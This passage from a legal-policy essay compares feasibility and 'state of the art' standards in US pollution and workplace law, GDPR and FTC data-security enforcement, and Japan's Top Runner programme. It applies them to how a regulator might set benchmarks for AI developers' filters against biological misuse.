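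EPA had relied mainly on tests at two plants, and both results were open to dispute. Testers at a Pennsylvania plant measured about 0.202 pounds of dust per ton, but an engineer who reviewed the data for one manufacturer calculated that the true figure was about 0.404, which was over the limit. A kiln in Oregon exceeded the proposed limit and passed only under a revised test method. EPA disclosed the details too late for the companies to comment before it adopted the limit, and it never answered the engineer. The D.C. Circuit sent the standard back for those reasons, without deciding that two plants were too few. After EPA reconsidered the evidence, the same court upheld the cement standards in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

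The D.C. Circuit's *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) helps explain how so little evidence could be enough. The system has to be adequately demonstrated, but the numerical limit only has to be achievable. EPA could therefore take a type of filter that already worked and set a limit that plants didn't yet routinely meet, provided it had good reason to think they could meet it with that filter.

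In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the same court reviewed a longer-range prediction. Congress had required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, but allowed a year's delay if the necessary technology wasn't available. Carmakers asked for the delay, and EPA refused. The carmakers' test cars had generally failed, but EPA adjusted the results using assumptions about how production cars would perform and predicted that the companies could comply. The court found the prediction too weakly supported. Once the companies had produced evidence that the technology wasn't available, EPA had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. The judges were influenced by the fact that wrongly refusing the delay could seriously damage a major industry, while a year's delay would do little harm to the air.

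Although the carmakers won on other points, the court held that technology could count as available even if it left drivers with fewer models and engine types, as long as the industry could meet the basic demand for cars. By the same reasoning, a court might give little weight to an AI developer's argument that a safeguard makes its model slower or less entertaining.

The time before a limit takes effect also matters. The cement limit applied to new plants immediately, so the D.C. Circuit gave EPA less room to rely on predictions than it would have given for a limit one or two years away.

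### What is feasible for an industry

Courts allowed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, to go further. In 1974, after workers in plastics factories had died of a rare liver cancer, OSHA cut the permitted exposure to vinyl chloride gas to one part per million, averaged over eight hours. Manufacturers said they couldn't reach that level. In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. OSHA* (1975), a federal appeals court in New York upheld the limit. It held that OSHA was "not restricted by the status quo" and could require companies to improve existing technology or develop something new. Where ventilation and better equipment weren't enough, workers could wear respirators.

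*United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980) turned this into a more precise test. OSHA had set a strict limit on lead in factory air and given some industries years to comply, with primary smelters getting ten. The D.C. Circuit required OSHA to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could meet the limit in most of its operations. OSHA could base the limit on what only the most advanced plants had achieved, even if just in some operations and some of the time. It could also rely on technology that did not yet exist, if the evidence suggested that companies could develop it in time with serious effort.

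OSHA also had to estimate the costs and show that they probably wouldn't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, though some marginal firms might close. A firm that couldn't comply could say so when OSHA tried to enforce the limit, but its difficulties didn't invalidate the limit for other firms. The court upheld the limit for several industries, including smelting and battery making, and sent it back for many others because OSHA had too little evidence about them.

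This test protects workers from a race to the bottom. If a standard had to be feasible for every firm, the company that had spent least on safety could keep the standard weak for the whole industry.

### How much cost matters

The statutes treat cost differently, and small differences in wording have had large effects. The D.C. Circuit refused to make EPA weigh the benefit of cleaner air against its cost, as the cement manufacturers wanted, partly because the benefit was hard to quantify. EPA had estimated that pollution controls would account for about 12% of the investment in a typical new plant and 5% to 7% of its operating costs, depending on the equipment. A study had also found that cement makers could pass the cost on to customers without losing much business to steel or asphalt. The court found this enough to show that EPA had taken cost into account, but told the agency to consider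 whether the limit would rule out cheaper kinds of plant.

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the US Supreme Court rejected the industry's argument that OSHA had to show that the benefits of its cotton dust limit justified the costs. Cotton dust causes a lung disease in textile workers, and the statute required OSHA to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". The Court read "feasible" as capable of being done. It reasoned that Congress, by choosing that word, had already put workers' health ahead of other considerations, up to the point where protection became unachievable.

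In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court allowed EPA to compare costs with benefits when setting a "best technology" standard. Power stations that draw cooling water from rivers kill large numbers of fish, and the Clean Water Act requires their intakes to reflect the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". Recirculating the water would save the most fish, but EPA estimated that it would cost existing stations about $3.5 billion a year, roughly nine times as much as the rule EPA adopted. The Court reasoned that the "best" technology could be the most efficient one rather than the one that saves the most fish. It didn't hold that EPA had to compare costs with benefits.

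In Germany, the *Kalkar* judgment required the best possible protection against danger and tolerated only risks so small that damage was practically ruled out. Marburger objects that engineers can make almost any plant slightly safer by spending more, so a duty that ignored cost would never end. Marburger considers cost irrelevant where the danger is clear, but once an accident is sufficiently unlikely, would let an operator refuse a further precaution whose expense is out of proportion to the gain. Whether danger begins at a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million is a value judgment, and safety should have priority in cases of doubt.

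Suppose Birch's filter would cost Alder $20 million a year, or 2% of its operating costs, and prevent $12 million a year in expected harm. Under Hand's formula, Alder would not be negligent for going without it. Under a statute like the one in *Donovan*, a regulator could still require it, because a 2% increase in costs is unlikely to threaten the industry. Under the wording in *Entergy*, the regulator could decide either way. A law on AI safeguards that says only "best available" would therefore give wide discretion to whoever applies it.

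### Applying the tests to one developer's filter

Suppose a regulator wants every public model with expert knowledge of viruses to have a filter that lets through at most 5 of 100 attacks in a standard test. One developer, Birch, has a filter that lets through 3, and no other developer's filter performs nearly as well.

The American cases don't prevent a regulator from relying on a single firm. Birch uses the filter with real customers, so it is more than an experiment. Nor does the best system have to be common. When EPA set limits for lime kilns, it counted fabric filters among the "best systems", although only 24% of kilns used them, according to the D.C. Circuit. (For toxic air pollutants, a different American rule starts from the average of the best performers.)

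The weak point is the test result. If an outside researcher repeats the attacks and 6 in 100 succeed, the regulator has to give a reasoned answer, as EPA had to after the engineer doubled its dust figure. The regulator also has to show that Birch's results are relevant to other developers. In the 1980 lime case, the court sent EPA's limits back because the agency hadn't shown that the plants it tested were representative of the industry. Birch's results might not be representative if its customers mostly ask short questions in English while Alder's upload long documents in twenty languages.

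A regulator might also use evidence from another industry. In the cement case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that a device's performance in one industry can be evidence of what is possible in another, but it didn't require EPA to treat industries alike. EPA's limit for power stations was more than three times as high as its limit for cement plants, because nobody had applied fabric filters to coal-fired power stations. Similarly, email companies' long experience with spam filters shows that software can screen huge numbers of messages cheaply, but not that it can recognise a disguised question about viruses. Evidence may not carry over even within the AI industry. Birch's filter works only on a model that customers use through Birch's servers, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without the filter. A limit based on Birch's results would therefore need separate evidence for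 open models.

With enough time, the regulator could require more than Birch now achieves. If the limit applied tomorrow, the strictest one the evidence would support is about 5 in 100. If it applied in two years, the regulator might justify 1 in 100 by identifying the improvements it expects and letting critics check its assumptions. The lead case would support relying on methods still in development. Predicting that AI safety will improve only because it has improved before would be the kind of "crystal ball" forecasting that the courts rejected.

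Alder's difficulties wouldn't make the limit infeasible if the typical developer could comply. But this test suits an industry with hundreds of firms better than one with six. It is hard to say which of six very different companies is typical, and the closure of even one would arguably change the industry's competitive structure. A small group of developers could therefore use the test against a regulator more easily than the battery makers could.

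### Where the comparison with pollution fails

An inspector can weigh the dust from a cement kiln. The dispute over the Pennsylvania plant shows that this measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, but both sides agreed on what they were trying to measure. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AI model's filter. If a test finds that 3 in 100 attacks succeed, that result depends on who the attackers were, how long they tried and what counted as success, and another reasonable choice might give 20 in 100. The cement limit was also a two-hour average, so a plant could make up for a bad ten minutes, whereas a single successful attack on a model might be enough for a catastrophe.

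Pollution equipment is also easier to buy than Birch's filter. A cement company could order a fabric filter from a supplier that wanted to sell as many as possible. Birch has no interest in selling its filter widely, and it might keep the design secret to stay ahead of Alder or because publication would help attackers. A regulator could show that the filter works, and the other developers might still have to invent their own. Requiring such a filter would then be technology-forcing for everyone except Birch, and the other developers would need time to comply.

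The American tests also assume that an agency proposes a number, discloses its evidence and answers objections before companies have to comply. In the EU's pollution law, official documents on best available techniques serve a similar purpose. The Code of Practice has no comparable step, so Alder might not learn that the AI Office regards Birch's filter as the benchmark until the office asks Alder to justify its own.

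Finally, a kiln's dust doesn't change in response to the filter that catches it, so once engineers had shown that a fabric filter worked at one plant, they could expect it to keep working if the company maintained it. Attackers, however, study a model's filter and share what they find, so Birch's result of 3 in 100 might be out of date within a month. A regulator that gave the industry two years to match that result could end up requiring everyone to install a filter that no longer worked.

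## Can so open a duty be enforced?

Attackers keep adapting to the defences of companies that hold personal data, as they do to Birch's filter. Lawmakers have responded by requiring "appropriate" or "reasonable" security without listing the measures. Regulators have punished companies under such wording for years, mostly for lacking a basic protection. Cases against companies whose protection was merely worse than a rival's are harder to find, and an AI regulator would have to bring that kind of case against Alder.

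### State of the art as one factor among several

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data on their behalf. Both must achieve "a level of security appropriate to the risk". When choosing measures, they must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of possible harm to people. The article mentions encryption and regular testing, but requires them only "as appropriate".

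"State of the art" therefore requires less here than in the EU Code's rules on evaluation, because a controller need not use the best available protection if its cost is out of proportion to the risk. Suppose a new intrusion-detection system costs €200,000 a year. A hospital group with 5 million patient records may have to buy it, while a dentist with 2,000 records need not. If the price falls to €500, the dentist will find it hard to justify going without it. The duty can thus become stricter when a safeguard gets cheaper, even if nobody invents a better one.

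### What a successful attack proves

In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and published personal data online. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared somebody might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. She lost in the first court, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency had neglected its security. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the EU's highest court how to apply Article 32.

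In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Case C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a successful hack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risk and "in no way purports to eliminate" it, and their right to show that they complied would be meaningless if every breach settled the matter against them. But the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, even when a victim sues for damages. The court thought that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect.

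A national court has to examine the measures in two steps. It first identifies the risks, with their likelihood and severity, and then asks whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. Controllers have some discretion, but the court must look beyond their intentions to the measures themselves, how the controller applied them and their practical effect. A written policy against weak passwords, for example, would count for little if half the staff ignored it. Judges may use an expert's report, but national law can't require one in every case or treat one as conclusive.

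The agency had also argued that it couldn't be liable for a crime committed by outsiders. The court held that the outsiders' crime doesn't by itself excuse a controller. If the controller's own violation of the GDPR made the attack possible, it has to pay compensation unless it proves that the violation didn't cause the damage.

### The fair-notice objection

American regulators have enforced data security under a much vaguer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may act against "unfair" business practices, a term that Congress deliberately left open in 1914. A Senate committee explained that if Congress wrote 20 such practices into the law, "it would be quite possible to invent others". Under a later amendment, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In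 2005, the FTC began applying this test to companies with poor data security, and nearly all of them settled.

According to the FTC, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham contested the FTC's case, arguing that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The US Constitution forbids punishing people under a law that doesn't give fair notice of what it prohibits, and an AI developer could make the same objection to the words "state of the art".

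The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) rejected the objection at an early stage of the case. The federal appeals court first considered how much notice the company was entitled to. If judges are going to defer to an agency's interpretation of a rule, a company must be able to find out that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". Wyndham, however, had insisted that the FTC had issued nothing that deserved deference. In that case the judges would interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham needed only fair notice of what the statute meant. (The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference for statutes in 2024, though judges may still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations.)

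A civil statute regulating business fails the fair notice requirement only if it is so vague that it is "no rule or standard at all". Under the unfairness test, a company must compare the likely harm to consumers with the cost of better security, which it can do before anything goes wrong. The judges admitted that some cases would be borderline, but held that a company has no right to a law precise enough to eliminate them all.

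Wyndham's case wasn't close. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network, rather than weak ones, and that it left some customer files unencrypted. At one hotel, according to the complaint, the user name and password were both "micros", after the software's developer. The FTC had published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of these practices, and it had brought a very similar complaint against a card-payment company in 2006. The judges thought that, after the second break-in, Wyndham should have realised that a court might find its security unfair.

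Because the appeal came before any trial, the court took the FTC's allegations as true and never decided whether Wyndham had broken the law. It also agreed with Wyndham that the guide couldn't have provided ascertainable certainty, since no particular practice in it was described as compulsory. The decision would therefore be strong authority against an AI developer that released a dangerous model with no filter. But Alder has a filter, and would argue that no published source specified how good it had to be.

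### An order that only repeats the duty

The FTC did worse in a case against LabMD, a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, somebody installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. The security company Tiversa found the file in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

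The FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and therefore unfair. In 2016 it ordered the laboratory, which had gone out of business, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit struck down the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The judges assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be an unfair practice, but held that the order was unenforceable because of its "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

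They reached this conclusion by imagining what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce the order. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD has broken the order because its programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC testifies that it does. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them, and the FTC has to prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, so it must lose. If the judge tells LabMD to add x anyway, the judge has rewritten the order at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had obeyed it. The FTC could then ask for y and z in the same way, until the judge was in effect managing the laboratory's computers.

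The objection concerns when someone decides what "reasonable" means, not whether the word has a meaning, since juries choose between experts on that question in every disputed negligence case. A statute applies to everyone in advance, and a tribunal hears evidence and decides whether a firm's conduct fell short before the firm suffers any consequence. An order comes at the end of that process and requires one firm to make changes. LabMD would have risked up to $41,484 per violation, or per day, for disobeying its order. If the order merely repeats the statute, the firm has gone through a whole trial without learning what it must do, and will find out only when it faces the penalty.

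The FTC could have avoided this. According to the judges, if it had complained only about LimeWire, it might have obtained a narrow order telling LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy observed that the Eleventh Circuit seemingly avoided a conflict with the *Wyndham* decision by leaving open whether careless security is unfair. A regulator can rely on both cases if it judges a firm's past conduct by the open standard and orders future changes in specific terms.

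Specific orders become outdated, however. The LabMD order was to last until at least 2036, and a list of measures written in 2016 would look old by then. The FTC could ask to modify an order as technology changed, but LabMD would be entitled to notice and a hearing each time. *LabMD* therefore brings back the main weakness of a fixed standard, although only for firms already under an order.

### Published guidance as the yardstick

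Regulators usually rely on guidance published by others when they have to say what a company should have done. A detailed recent example comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. Article 32 of that version has the same wording on the state of the art and cost. In March 2023, hackers entered the network of Capita, a large outsourcing company that administers pensions, and took data on more than 6.6 million people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million.

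Within about four and a half hours of breaking in, the attacker controlled an administrator's account and could use it to move between parts of the network. According to the notice, Capita had no "tiering", which confines each administrator account to one layer of the network so that an intruder who steals a minor account can't reach the most sensitive systems. It also had no system for granting administrators' powers only when needed, and it responded too slowly to security alerts.

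To show that these protections were part of the state of the art, the ICO cited a February 2018 recommendation of tiering by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security. It also relied on advice from Microsoft and two widely used sets of security standards. It didn't have to decide which form of protection was best, because many suitable products existed and Capita used none of them.

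The ICO accepted that tiering was complex and possibly expensive for such a large network, but it expected more of a company with Capita's size and resources. Its best evidence was that security testers hired by Capita had reported the lack of tiering at least three times in the eight months before the attack. During the recovery, Microsoft quickly installed the foundations of a tiering system, so the ICO saw no practical reason why Capita couldn't have done the same earlier.

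A regulator can easily get the date wrong. For one set of standards, the ICO cited a version published in June 2024, 15 months after the attack. The point still holds because, as a footnote explains, the relevant requirements had been in the standards since 2015. In a field where guidance was changing every few months, such a mistake could lose a case.

No court has tested the ICO's reasoning. After the ICO proposed fines of £45 million, Capita settled, admitted the infringements and agreed not to appeal. Capita complained of legal uncertainty only about the rules for calculating fines. It objected that the ICO had published its current guidance on them a year after the attack. The ICO answered that the factors it must consider had been in the legislation since 2018 and that the guidance merely explained them.

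France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is less open about the standard it applied. The CNIL's *Data breach* (2026) announces fines totalling €42 million for the telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile, after an attacker reached data on 24 million subscriber contracts. It describes weak login checks for remote employees and ineffective detection of unusual activity as failures of basic security, but doesn't name the guidance the CNIL used. The CNIL's order is more definite than the one in *LabMD*, because it gives the companies three months to finish introducing the measures they had begun during the case.

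The CNIL has also announced that it plans to inspect whether companies use multi-factor authentication for people with remote access to certain databases, according to Data Protection Report's *Cybersecurity and personal data* (2026). It refers companies to its own recommendations and those of the national cybersecurity agency, and companies without multi-factor authentication may face enforcement proceedings. Article 32 hasn't changed, but a French company that reads the announcement can no longer plausibly say it didn't know the CNIL expects this measure.

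A guide can also try to define the state of the art directly. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, publishes one, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has helped make it available in English. The guide rates security measures by how widely experts recognise them and how well they have worked in practice, which places each measure on a scale much like the three grades in the *Kalkar* judgment. The guide isn't law, and a company may protect its data in another way. But a company that lacks a highly rated measure will have to explain why, and a small firm without its own experts can read the guide before it buys anything.

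### What an AI regulator would need

Suppose attackers jailbreak Alder's model to get detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and the EU's AI Office opens a case. If judges follow the reasoning in the Bulgarian case, the jailbreak alone won't prove that Alder's safeguards were inadequate. The AI Office would have to look at all the safeguards together, as Alder actually ran them.

The rule on the burden of proof is harder to transfer. The judges based it on GDPR provisions that require controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 55 of the AI Act similarly requires providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate adequate alternative means of compliance. But Article 101 allows a fine only if the Commission finds that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. The Commission should therefore expect to have to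 prove its case against Alder.

It would need evidence that a better safeguard existed, that Alder knew or should have known about it, and that Alder could have used it in time. Birch's published result of 3 successful attacks in 100 would help show the first. Alder's own tests might establish the second, as the testers' reports did for Capita. The third is harder to show because Alder can't buy Birch's filter, whereas Capita could get tiering from Microsoft.

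The AI Office should keep dated copies of published attacks, test results and other developers' safety documents as they appear, because by the time of a hearing the web pages may have changed and people will know things that nobody knew at the time. The Code requires signatories to justify their methods on request, so the Office can get each one's reasons on record early.

The AI Office can take most of its standard for securing model weights from existing security guidance. Tiering, for example, protects weights for the same reason that it protects pension records, and the advice on it is years old. The AI Office has no comparable guidance on filters against biological misuse. It could publish some, or it could start with developers that have no serious filter at all, as the FTC in effect did with Wyndham.

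If it wins, it should not order Alder to "use state-of-the-art safeguards". EU courts don't have to follow *LabMD*, but they could just as easily face the problem of two disagreeing experts. A better order would give Alder 90 days to cut the success rate of attacks in a named test to below 5%, or to show that another method protects the public equally well. It could also require Alder to repeat the test every quarter, using the latest published version, and to fix any new weakness within 60 days. The requirements would then keep pace with new attacks, and both sides could still tell whether Alder had complied.

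### Whether vagueness punishes careful firms

The lack of fair notice also affects how companies behave. A careful company that doesn't know what the duty requires will do more than it has to, perhaps by spending too much or holding back a useful model, while a careless one may gamble that the regulator won't be able to prove a breach. What a company learns from testing can also count against it, as knowledge of the noise danger did against Pretty Polly. Capita would have been in a somewhat stronger position if nobody had reported the flaw before the attack.

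The usual reply is that a precise list soon goes out of date and lets attackers know which defences to expect. Lists can also give false comfort. Capita held accreditation under ISO 27001, a leading international standard for managing information security, but still lacked a protection that the government had been recommending for five years. A regulator can also punish a company that doesn't test its systems. The ICO criticised Capita for apparently never having tested the systems the hackers took the data from.

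This reply is convincing for basic protections. Any responsible company would have known without a statute that "micros" was a bad password. The reply is less convincing at the forefront of research, where a developer can't look up this month's best test for biological risk in an official guide. The first developer to fall behind on such a test has a good argument that the regulator should issue a specific order before fining it. Once that order is published, the next developer will find the argument much harder to make.

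## How does a benchmark taken from the best performers rise?

A regulator that orders Alder to do as well as its competitors first has to turn their results into a single figure. It could use the best result, an average of the better ones, or the median. The choice determines how strict the duty is today and whether it ever gets stricter.

### Five developers and three rules

Suppose an outside tester scores the safeguards of five developers on a scale with no upper limit. Birch gets 90, Cedar 80, Dogwood 60, Alder 50 and Elm 40. If everyone has to match the best, the required score is 90. If they have to match the average of the top two, it is 85. If they have to match the median, or middle score, it is 60, and only Alder and Elm have to improve.

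Suppose each firm below the duty does just enough to reach it. Firms above it stay where they are, except Birch, which improves by 5 points each round whatever the law requires. The tester then scores every firm again and the regulator recalculates the duty.

| Rule | Duty, round 1 | Scores, round 2 | Duty, round 2 | Scores, round 3 | Duty, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best | 90 | 95, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 95 | 100, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 100 |
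| Average of the top two | 85 | 95, 85, 85, 85, 85 | 90 | 100, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 95 |
| Match the median | 60 | 95, 80, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 100, 80, 60, 60, 60 | 60 |

Under the median rule, Alder and Elm catch up with Dogwood at 60. With three of the five firms at that level, the median stays at 60 even as Birch's lead over the duty grows from 30 points to 40. The median will rise only if at least three firms choose to do more than the law requires.

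All three rules are weighted averages. Rank the scores from the highest, s₁, to the lowest, sₙ, and give each rank a weight w, so that the weights add up to 1. The duty D is then:

D = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

"Match the best" puts all the weight on s₁, the top-two rule puts half each on s₁ and s₂, and the median rule puts all of it on s₃. Once the laggards have caught up, nobody is below the old duty, so the change depends only on how far firms exceed it. With the new scores and the old duty:

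rise in D = w₁(s₁ − D) + w₂(s₂ − D) + … + wₙ(sₙ − D)

In round 2 of the top-two rule, for example, Birch is 10 points above the old duty and has half the weight, so the duty rises by 5. A duty of this kind rises only if a firm whose score carries weight does more than the law requires.

If Birch stopped improving at 90, the duty to match the best would stay at 90. The top-two average would keep rising for a while, from 85 to 87.5 and then 88.75, but could never pass 90.

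### What the cleanest plants achieve

American law on toxic air pollution has used a benchmark of this kind since 1990. Before then, EPA had to work out how dangerous each pollutant was before limiting it, and in 18 years it had regulated only seven chemicals. Congress then listed nearly 200 pollutants and told EPA to set limits starting from what the cleanest plants were already achieving.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2014), the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which EPA has data. If EPA has data on all 100 plants in an industry, the 12 cleanest determine that average. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. The average for existing plants leaves out those that have only recently reached the strictest rates, so the newest improvements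 don't count straight away.

EPA calls these minimum requirements "floors", although they are upper limits on emissions. It sets them without considering cost. It then considers whether plants could achieve a stricter limit, this time taking cost into account.

The statute refers to what the best plants have "achieved", and EPA and environmental groups spent years in court over that word. EPA identified the technology that the best plants used, then set the limit at the worst result from any plant using it. If that technology was a type of filter, and three cement plants using it emitted 2, 5 and 9 units of a pollutant, the limit would be 9. EPA reasoned that even the best plant sometimes emits more than usual, and that emissions from other plants with the same equipment indicate how much more it might emit.

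In *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Ginsburg and Tatel, 2000), the D.C. Circuit let EPA keep this method for dust and dioxins from cement plants, but required the method to give a reasonable estimate of how the best plants perform. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had a good argument that it might not, because the cleanest plants could be using cleaner fuel or raw materials as well as filters. The judges didn't consider this argument because the group had left it out of its opening brief.

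EPA lost on mercury, hydrogen chloride and hydrocarbons. It had set no limits for them because it found no cement plants with equipment to control them. The judges held that EPA had to set a limit for every listed pollutant. If the same rule applied to AI, a risk would need a benchmark even if no developer had a safeguard against it, and the benchmark could come from whichever developer had the best result.

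In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit rejected EPA's method of setting emission limits for plants that burn hazardous waste. EPA had argued that every plant with the chosen technology must be able to meet the limit. The court replied that the minimum standard must reflect what the best performers "actually achieve", whether or not other plants can match it. EPA could allow for days when the best plants emit more than usual, but it had no evidence that the worst plants' results predicted emissions on those days. In the example, a limit of 9 would be lawful only if EPA could show that the plant emitting 2 units sometimes emits about 9.

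EPA first proposed a limit for large existing brick kilns based on the most effective equipment. Brickmakers objected that some kilns had no sewer for its wastewater and that alternative equipment would disrupt production. EPA then switched to a less effective technology, in effect redefining the best performers as those that everyone else could copy. The D.C. Circuit struck down the whole set of standards in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007).

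EPA had also dismissed as "happenstance" the fact that some kilns are cleaner because they sit near cleaner clay. The court held that a low emission level counts as achieved even if the owner did nothing to bring it about. This is hard on a brickmaker with dirty clay, since hauling clay over long distances isn't practical. Judge Williams agreed with the result but noted the paradox that what some plants have achieved may not be achievable for others at any sensible cost. He suggested that EPA could sort plants into narrower categories so that each is compared with similar plants.

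Luck can matter for AI developers too. If Elm's customers are mostly accountants, hardly anyone will try to get a virus recipe from its model, and its record will look excellent. A regulator could avoid rewarding luck by running the same attacks against every model, but a model with little knowledge of biology would still do well without any safeguards.

### A benchmark that EPA calculates only once

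The *Cement Kiln* reading makes the first limit strict but doesn't make it rise, because EPA doesn't have to repeat the calculation. The statute requires EPA to review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary", taking account of developments in practices and technology.

In *National Association for Surface Finishing v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), a case about chrome-plating plants, environmental groups argued that revising the limits requires a new floor. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument, saying that earlier decisions obliged it to. It accepted that a new floor would presumably be stricter, since it would be based on the best plants' results after several years under the old limits. In the example of the five developers, this law would use the formula only in round 1. In later rounds, an official would decide whether to raise the duty and could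 refuse because of the cost.

California, for example, already required stricter controls on chrome platers than the rest of the country did. In practice this meant high-efficiency filters, and plants there had installed them. A new floor might have reflected those plants' controls regardless of cost. In its review, EPA considered requiring similar controls nationally but decided that the small reduction in risk didn't justify the expense, especially for small businesses.

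EPA tightened the limits in 2012. Two years earlier it had proposed to leave them unchanged, but it then collected more data, including results from 301 plants, and found that the industry was performing better than it had thought. It also counted an old method as a "development" if the method had become cheaper or more effective. The first limits dated from 1995, and EPA had not done the full review on time, so the change took 17 years and depended partly on EPA collecting more data.

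A review can still raise a standard a great deal. ELR's *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), a summary of another case about a revised standard, reports that EPA cut the emissions allowed from lead smelters by 90%. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, on ordinary pollutants from new plants, comes closer to building the formula into later reviews. If enforcement shows that plants are outperforming the standard, EPA must consider those results when it revises the standard, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

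### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan had energy-efficiency standards for appliances from 1980, but they led to little improvement. *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program* attributes this to officials seldom revising the standards and mostly negotiating them with industry. By the 1990s, new appliances were no longer much more efficient than the ones they replaced. In 1999 Japan started the Top Runner programme, which now covers 31 products, according to the IEA's *Top Runner Programme*.

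The programme applies the "match the best" rule with a delay. A committee looks for the most efficient product on sale in a category, such as refrigerators of a certain size. That product's efficiency becomes the target, which every large manufacturer and importer must meet by a set year, on average across the units it sells. Siderius and Nakagami, who compared the programme with the EU's efficiency rules, put the time allowed at 3 to 11 years. When the target year approaches, or earlier if firms have already met the target, the committee looks again for the most efficient product.

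In practice the committees don't always set the target at the level of the best product. Nordqvist (2007) explains in *The Top Runner policy concept* that manufacturers sit on the committees and help negotiate the targets. A committee may disregard the best product if its lead comes from a protected design that others can't use, and it may also leave out very expensive products. It can also set a target above the best product's performance if it expects the technology to improve, as happened with DVD players.

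In figures from Japan's energy conservation centre (ECCJ, 2006), the programme's early results mostly beat the forecasts. Later figures in slides published by APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, are more mixed.

| Product | Years | Improvement expected | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television sets | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
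| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Freezers | 1998–2004 | 22.9% | 29.6% |
| Rice cookers | 2003–2008 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Petrol cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |

The percentages for refrigerators are reductions in electricity use, while those for cars, as a note from APEC explains, are increases in the distance driven per litre. A gain of 48.8% for cars therefore means about a third less fuel per kilometre.

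As of 2007, Nordqvist had found no reported case of a firm missing its target, although a few manufacturers left the market as the deadline approached. The main sanction is publicity. The government first advises a firm privately, then names it, and only then can order it to comply and fine it. This approach seems to have worked well with Japanese manufacturers that care about their reputation at home. Siderius and Nakagami doubt that it would work as well with foreign or little-known brands.

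It is harder to say how much of the improvement the programme caused. Siderius and Nakagami point out that beating a forecast so easily may mean the target was too low. Japan was also using energy labels, tax reductions for efficient cars and green purchasing by public bodies. *The Identification and Rebound Effect Evaluation of Equipment Energy Efficiency Improvement Policy* (Yu, Dewancker and Qian, 2020) notes that the effect of any one policy is hard to see when governments run several at once. bigEE, a website on energy efficiency in buildings, reports that appliance makers increased their research spending by 9.5%, but it attributes the increase to Top Runner and the labels together.

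The EU sets efficiency limits mainly by calculating which design costs consumers least over the product's life. Siderius and Nakagami found that improvements under the EU system and Japan's Top Runner were in the same range, although the European figures were largely projections. The formula for setting a standard may therefore matter less than whether officials revise the standard regularly. Japan's older standards were not revised regularly, but Top Runner has a target year that forces the committee to meet again.

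### Why a leader may want the duty to rise

So far Birch has improved by 5 points a round for no stated reason. It might care about safety or fear lawsuits, or it might improve because a higher duty hurts its competitors more than it hurts Birch.

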